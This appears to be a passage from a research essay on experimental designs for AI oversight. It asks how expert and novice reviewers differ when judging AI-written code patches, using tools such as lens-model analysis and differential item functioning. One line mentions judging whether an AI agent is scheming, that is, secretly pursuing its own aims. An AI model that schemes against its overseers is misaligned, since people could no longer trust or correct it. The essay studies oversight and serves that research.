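The averages can hide important differences. Suppose the gap had stayed at 35 with either sheet alone and fallen to 13 only with both. The Shapley method would credit each sheet with 11 points. It would give the same answer if either sheet alone had reduced the gap to 13 and adding the other had changed nothing. The first result would support the strong version of the third view, whereas the second might just mean that the sheets had much the same content. Experimenters should therefore report all four gaps as well as the shares.

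The design also needs many people. Suppose each of the four conditions has 25 experts and 25 novices, for a total of 200 people, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Each share would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points. The 15 points for conventions would be clearly above zero, but the 7 points for facts would be only about two standard errors above it. Few software projects have 100 maintainers, so this design would be easier to run in a field with many practitioners, such as emergency medicine.

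### Finding instructions that people read differently

A conventions sheet can correct a reading only if experts and novices start with different readings, so experimenters need tasks that the two groups read differently. Nair and Anish built a program that could serve as a first filter. It looks for software requirements that people with different amounts of background knowledge would interpret differently, using three collections of Wikipedia pages to represent those people. For the specification of a system that observes weather and road conditions, the novice collection contained 99 pages that matched the document's keywords. Adding pages from related categories produced an intermediate collection of 5,385 pages, and adding subcategories produced an expert collection of 31,774.

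The program works in several steps:

1. A language model picks out terms in a requirement that could have several meanings, and writes a question about each. For "regular reports", it might ask how often the system should produce them.
2. If the rest of the specification answers the questions, the program treats the requirement as clear.
3. Otherwise, it retrieves the three most relevant passages from each collection.
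4. It compares these passages in every combination of one novice, one intermediate and one expert passage, which makes 27 combinations.
5. If all three passages in any combination are similar enough, it assumes that people would interpret the requirement in the same way. If not, it flags the requirement.

Specialists in transport systems had marked 76 of the 288 requirements in two specifications as ambiguous in this sense. On the data that Nair and Anish kept for testing, the program using GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 0.75 for one specification and 0.76 for the other. Recall here is the average of the share of ambiguous requirements that the program flagged and the share of clear ones that it left alone, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

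That isn't accurate enough to choose the tasks for an experiment, but it could shorten the list of candidates. A few experts and novices could then write down how they understood each flagged instruction, and the experimenters could compare their interpretations, as Kamsties and colleagues recommend. The experimenters should also keep some tasks that everyone interprets alike, because the conventions sheet should help less on those.

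The program has two weaknesses for this purpose. A larger set of Wikipedia pages contains more facts, but probably not much about what practitioners expect of each other's work. Before labelling the requirements, the specialists also saw novice, intermediate and expert interpretations written by GPT-4, which may have influenced their labels.

More seriously, the program looks for ambiguous words, and many conventions concern something the instruction doesn't mention at all. One requirement was that a system should work out the severity of potholes from vehicle data. The specialists considered it ambiguous, but the program found no ambiguous term in it. The program would probably also miss the changelog in the Jinja task, since no word in the description suggests one. Experimenters could find tasks like this by looking through past reviews for patches that maintainers sent back because of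 something the original request didn't mention.

### Criteria written before the output

Another way to find out how someone reads a task is to have her write down her criteria for a good result before she sees any outputs. She then judges the outputs as usual, and experts score each of her verdicts against two lists of criteria, her own and one that most experts share. Experts have to apply both lists because the aim is to learn what her criteria imply when someone with enough knowledge applies them.

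| Her verdict | Correct by the experts' criteria | Wrong by the experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Correct by her own criteria | No error | Different reading |
| Wrong by her own criteria | Luck, or a criterion she didn't write down | Missing knowledge or skill |

Suppose the reviewer of the Jinja patch writes that the new option should work and be documented. If she then approves the patch, which meets her criteria but not the maintainers', she read the task differently. By contrast, suppose a designer writes that a model must predict which employees will leave, and then accepts a circular model. Her own criterion would have ruled it out, so a different reading isn't needed to explain the mistake.

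Szymanski and colleagues showed that collecting such criteria is practical. Their participants typically spent about ten minutes on each request before seeing any output. The researchers recommend that experts write their criteria at this stage, because seeing the output affects what people ask for. For example, one dietitian read a model's answer that began by calling a cereal a poor choice, and then wrote that an answer should say right away whether a food is ideal. The experts' and lay users' criteria generally became more alike after both groups had seen the same answers. An experimenter who collected criteria only at the end would therefore probably underestimate how differently the groups had read the task.

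Early lists have the opposite problem, because people leave out things they take for granted, as the dietitians did with readability. Judges should be able to add criteria later, as long as the experimenters record when they do. The experimenters also have to compare the content of the criteria, not just their number. In the mathematics tasks, teachers and lay users wrote the same average number of criteria about how to give hints (0.8 before seeing the answers and 1.6 afterwards), even though some of them wanted quite different hints.

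The experts may not share enough criteria to make a list. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current proposals for scalable oversight assume that one person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. In practice, experts are likely to disagree about some parts, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims.

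After the verdicts, the experimenters could also show each judge both readings by giving her the two lists in the same style, without saying who wrote which. She would choose the list that better suits the person who will use the work, then use it to judge the outputs again. This adapts the method of Stanovich and West, who let people answer a problem again after reading arguments for two different answers.

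If she switches to the experts' list and now judges correctly, she probably lacked only the conventions. If she switches but still misses the faults, she lacks knowledge or skill too. If she keeps her own list, she disagrees with the experts about what the user needs, and the experimenters have to decide whose standard should count. The experimenters should give experts the same choice, because some may prefer a lay user's criterion they hadn't thought of. The result would be misleading if the experts' list were obviously more technical, since people might choose it just because it looked professional.

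### Two people with the same score

People don't always judge by the criteria they write down. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) cites research in which practitioners making decisions weighted information differently from their organisations' guidelines. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inferring a person's criteria from her judgements, for example with the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*.

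In a typical study, someone judges many cases using several pieces of information, called cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes one in which physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides. The researchers compared these judgements with how many months each patient lived. In a sandwiching experiment, the expert panel's ratings would replace the months of survival.

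The analyst fits two linear formulas, one that predicts the panel's ratings from the cues and one that predicts the novice's. Each formula gives every cue a weight and adds up the results. For patches, the cues might be whether the code works, whether it has tests, whether it has a changelog entry and how clear the documentation is. The *lens model equation* then breaks down the novice's agreement with the panel:

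r = G·R₁·R₂ + C·√(1 − R₁²)·√(1 − R₂²)

- **r** is the correlation between the novice's ratings and the panel's.
- **R₁** is the correlation between the panel's ratings and the ratings that its formula predicts.
- **R₂** is the same figure for the novice. It is low if she rates similar patches differently from one time to the next.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the novice gives the cues the same relative weights as the panel.
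- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas fail to predict. It is above zero if the novice and the panel agree for reasons that the cues don't capture.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate 60 patches. Both have an R₁ of 0.9 and a C of 0.1. Ana has a G of 0.5 and an R₂ of 0.8, while Ben has a G of 0.95 and an R₂ of 0.41.

- **Ana:** 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.44 × 0.6 ≈ 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39
- **Ben:** 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.44 × 0.91 ≈ 0.35 + 0.04 = 0.39

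Ana and Ben agree with the panel equally well, but they have different problems. Ana applies her criteria consistently, but they aren't the panel's. She may care a lot about clear documentation and not at all about the changelog. Ben's criteria are nearly the same as the panel's, but he applies them erratically. Adopting the panel's weights would raise Ana's correlation with the panel to about 0.75, but Ben's only to 0.41. If Ben instead became as consistent as Ana, his would rise to about 0.71.

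A low G can mean that someone has read the task differently, but it can also mean that she is wrong about what the cues mean. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the equation to language models that judged whether reviews were truthful. After the later stages of their training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although this cue had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful cue. A person could make the same mistakes while wanting to find the truthful reviews as much as an expert does. Her G would be lower because she didn't know what gives a false review away.

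The experimenters could check for this by labelling the cues on half the patches, with notes such as "new tests: adequate" and "changelog entry: missing". If Ana's G rises on the labelled patches, she had probably been failing to notice things she cared about. If it stays low, she can see what is missing and doesn't think it matters much. The labels would also have to cover some things maintainers don't care about, or they would reveal what the panel wants.

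*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis of lens model studies, found that information about the task was the most effective form of feedback. This is encouraging for people like Ana, but such information can include facts about which cues predict the outcome as well as criteria for success, so the finding fits both of the first two views.

Linear formulas usually describe human judgement well, according to research reviewed in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025). But people become less consistent as the number of cues grows, and even experienced people weight cues differently. The experimenters should therefore calculate G for individual experts first, since a novice is unlikely to match the panel better than the experts do. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* makes the more basic criticism that the regression approach focuses on how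 well people judge, not on how they reach their judgements.

The method would also take 15 hours of each participant's time, assuming sixty patches at 15 minutes each. With far fewer patches, the formulas could fit the ratings by chance. *Represented but misread* addresses this risk by also reporting figures from cases not used to fit the formulas.

### Programmers new to a project

Test designers say a question shows *differential item functioning* when two groups answer it differently even though their members are equally able. They look for this when they suspect that a question is unfair. Cooper and Dunne's tennis competition question might show it, if working-class pupils did worse on it than other pupils who were equally good at mathematics.

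The same method could compare a project's maintainers with skilled programmers who are new to it, like METR's contractors. Everyone takes a programming test and then judges the same patches. For each patch, the analyst fits this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·K + c·M

Here p is a person's chance of judging the patch correctly, K is their score on the programming test, and M is 1 for maintainers and 0 for newcomers. The analyst estimates a, b and c from the data. If c is close to zero, maintainers do no better on that patch than newcomers with the same score. If c is large, something other than programming knowledge gives maintainers an advantage.

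In an invented example, the maintainers and newcomers being compared all scored between 15 and 17 out of 20 on the test. 80% of the maintainers and 78% of the newcomers reject a patch that crashes, so the maintainers' odds of being right are only 1.1 times the newcomers'. But 85% of the maintainers and 30% of the newcomers reject a patch that lacks a changelog entry, which makes the maintainers' odds about 13 times as high. If the gap came from programming knowledge alone, the two patches should have given similar results.

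The match depends on how well knowledge is measured. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026), a study of digital advisers for laptop buyers, divided people into novices and experts based on their own reports. It acknowledges that such reports can be biased and that splitting people into two groups loses information, and it recommends objective tests and a continuous scale of knowledge. The programming test must also avoid the project's own conventions, or it would partly measure the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

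Experimenters could choose the patches by using the same mixture of tasks as *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) and adding patches whose only defect is a broken convention. Each of the study's 36 participants supervised AI agents on six tasks, two with hidden defects, two with obvious defects and two with none. People who rated their Python skills more highly tended to be better supervisors, but results also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. With differences this large, an average over all the tasks could easily hide the few on which a convention matters.

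However, maintainers also know more facts about their own project. The reviewer who knew that Codex Cloud was listening for a particular name would have an advantage over an equally good programmer who did not, and this would make c large even though no convention was involved. The experimenters could reduce this problem by giving the newcomers a sheet of such facts or testing everyone on them. They could also ask people why they rejected each patch on which the groups differed.

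A single project may have too few maintainers for a reliable analysis, but projects could exchange reviewers. Maintainers of pytest and Sphinx would judge patches for both projects. Everyone would then be an insider for half the patches and a skilled outsider for the rest, so differences in general ability would largely cancel out. This still wouldn't show whether someone who can't program could use a project's conventions, which the experiment with the sheets would test.

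### Breaking the ban on expert material

The conventions sheet breaks sandwiching's ban on expert-written material, and so does the facts sheet if experts wrote it. If a participant judges well with an expert-written sheet, that doesn't show that people can supervise a model without experts, because experts told her what to look for. The experiment can therefore show what a gap consists of, but it can't show that an oversight method works.

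Experimenters can mostly keep to the ban in the other designs. A participant gets no help from experts when she writes her own criteria, rates a long series of patches or takes a programming test. Experimenters could add any of these tasks to an ordinary sandwiching experiment, as long as they hold back the experts' list, the labelled cues and the sheets of project facts until they have the main results.

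The diagnostic test would need separate participants, because people can't forget a convention once they have read it. One group would work with the sheets, and another would use the oversight method under the normal rules. The first group's results would make the second group's easier to interpret. In the invented example, the facts sheet alone reduced the gap from 35 points to 27. An oversight method that supplied the same facts but no conventions would probably have a similar effect. An experimenter who saw only the 8-point improvement might conclude that the method barely worked, even though it had supplied every fact on the sheet.

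If the method reduced the gap by 20 points instead, facts like those on the sheet would be unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The model might have helped participants apply what they knew, or its replies might have described the conventions without anyone asking about them. The experimenters could search the conversations for the first mention of a changelog and check whether participants' verdicts changed afterward.
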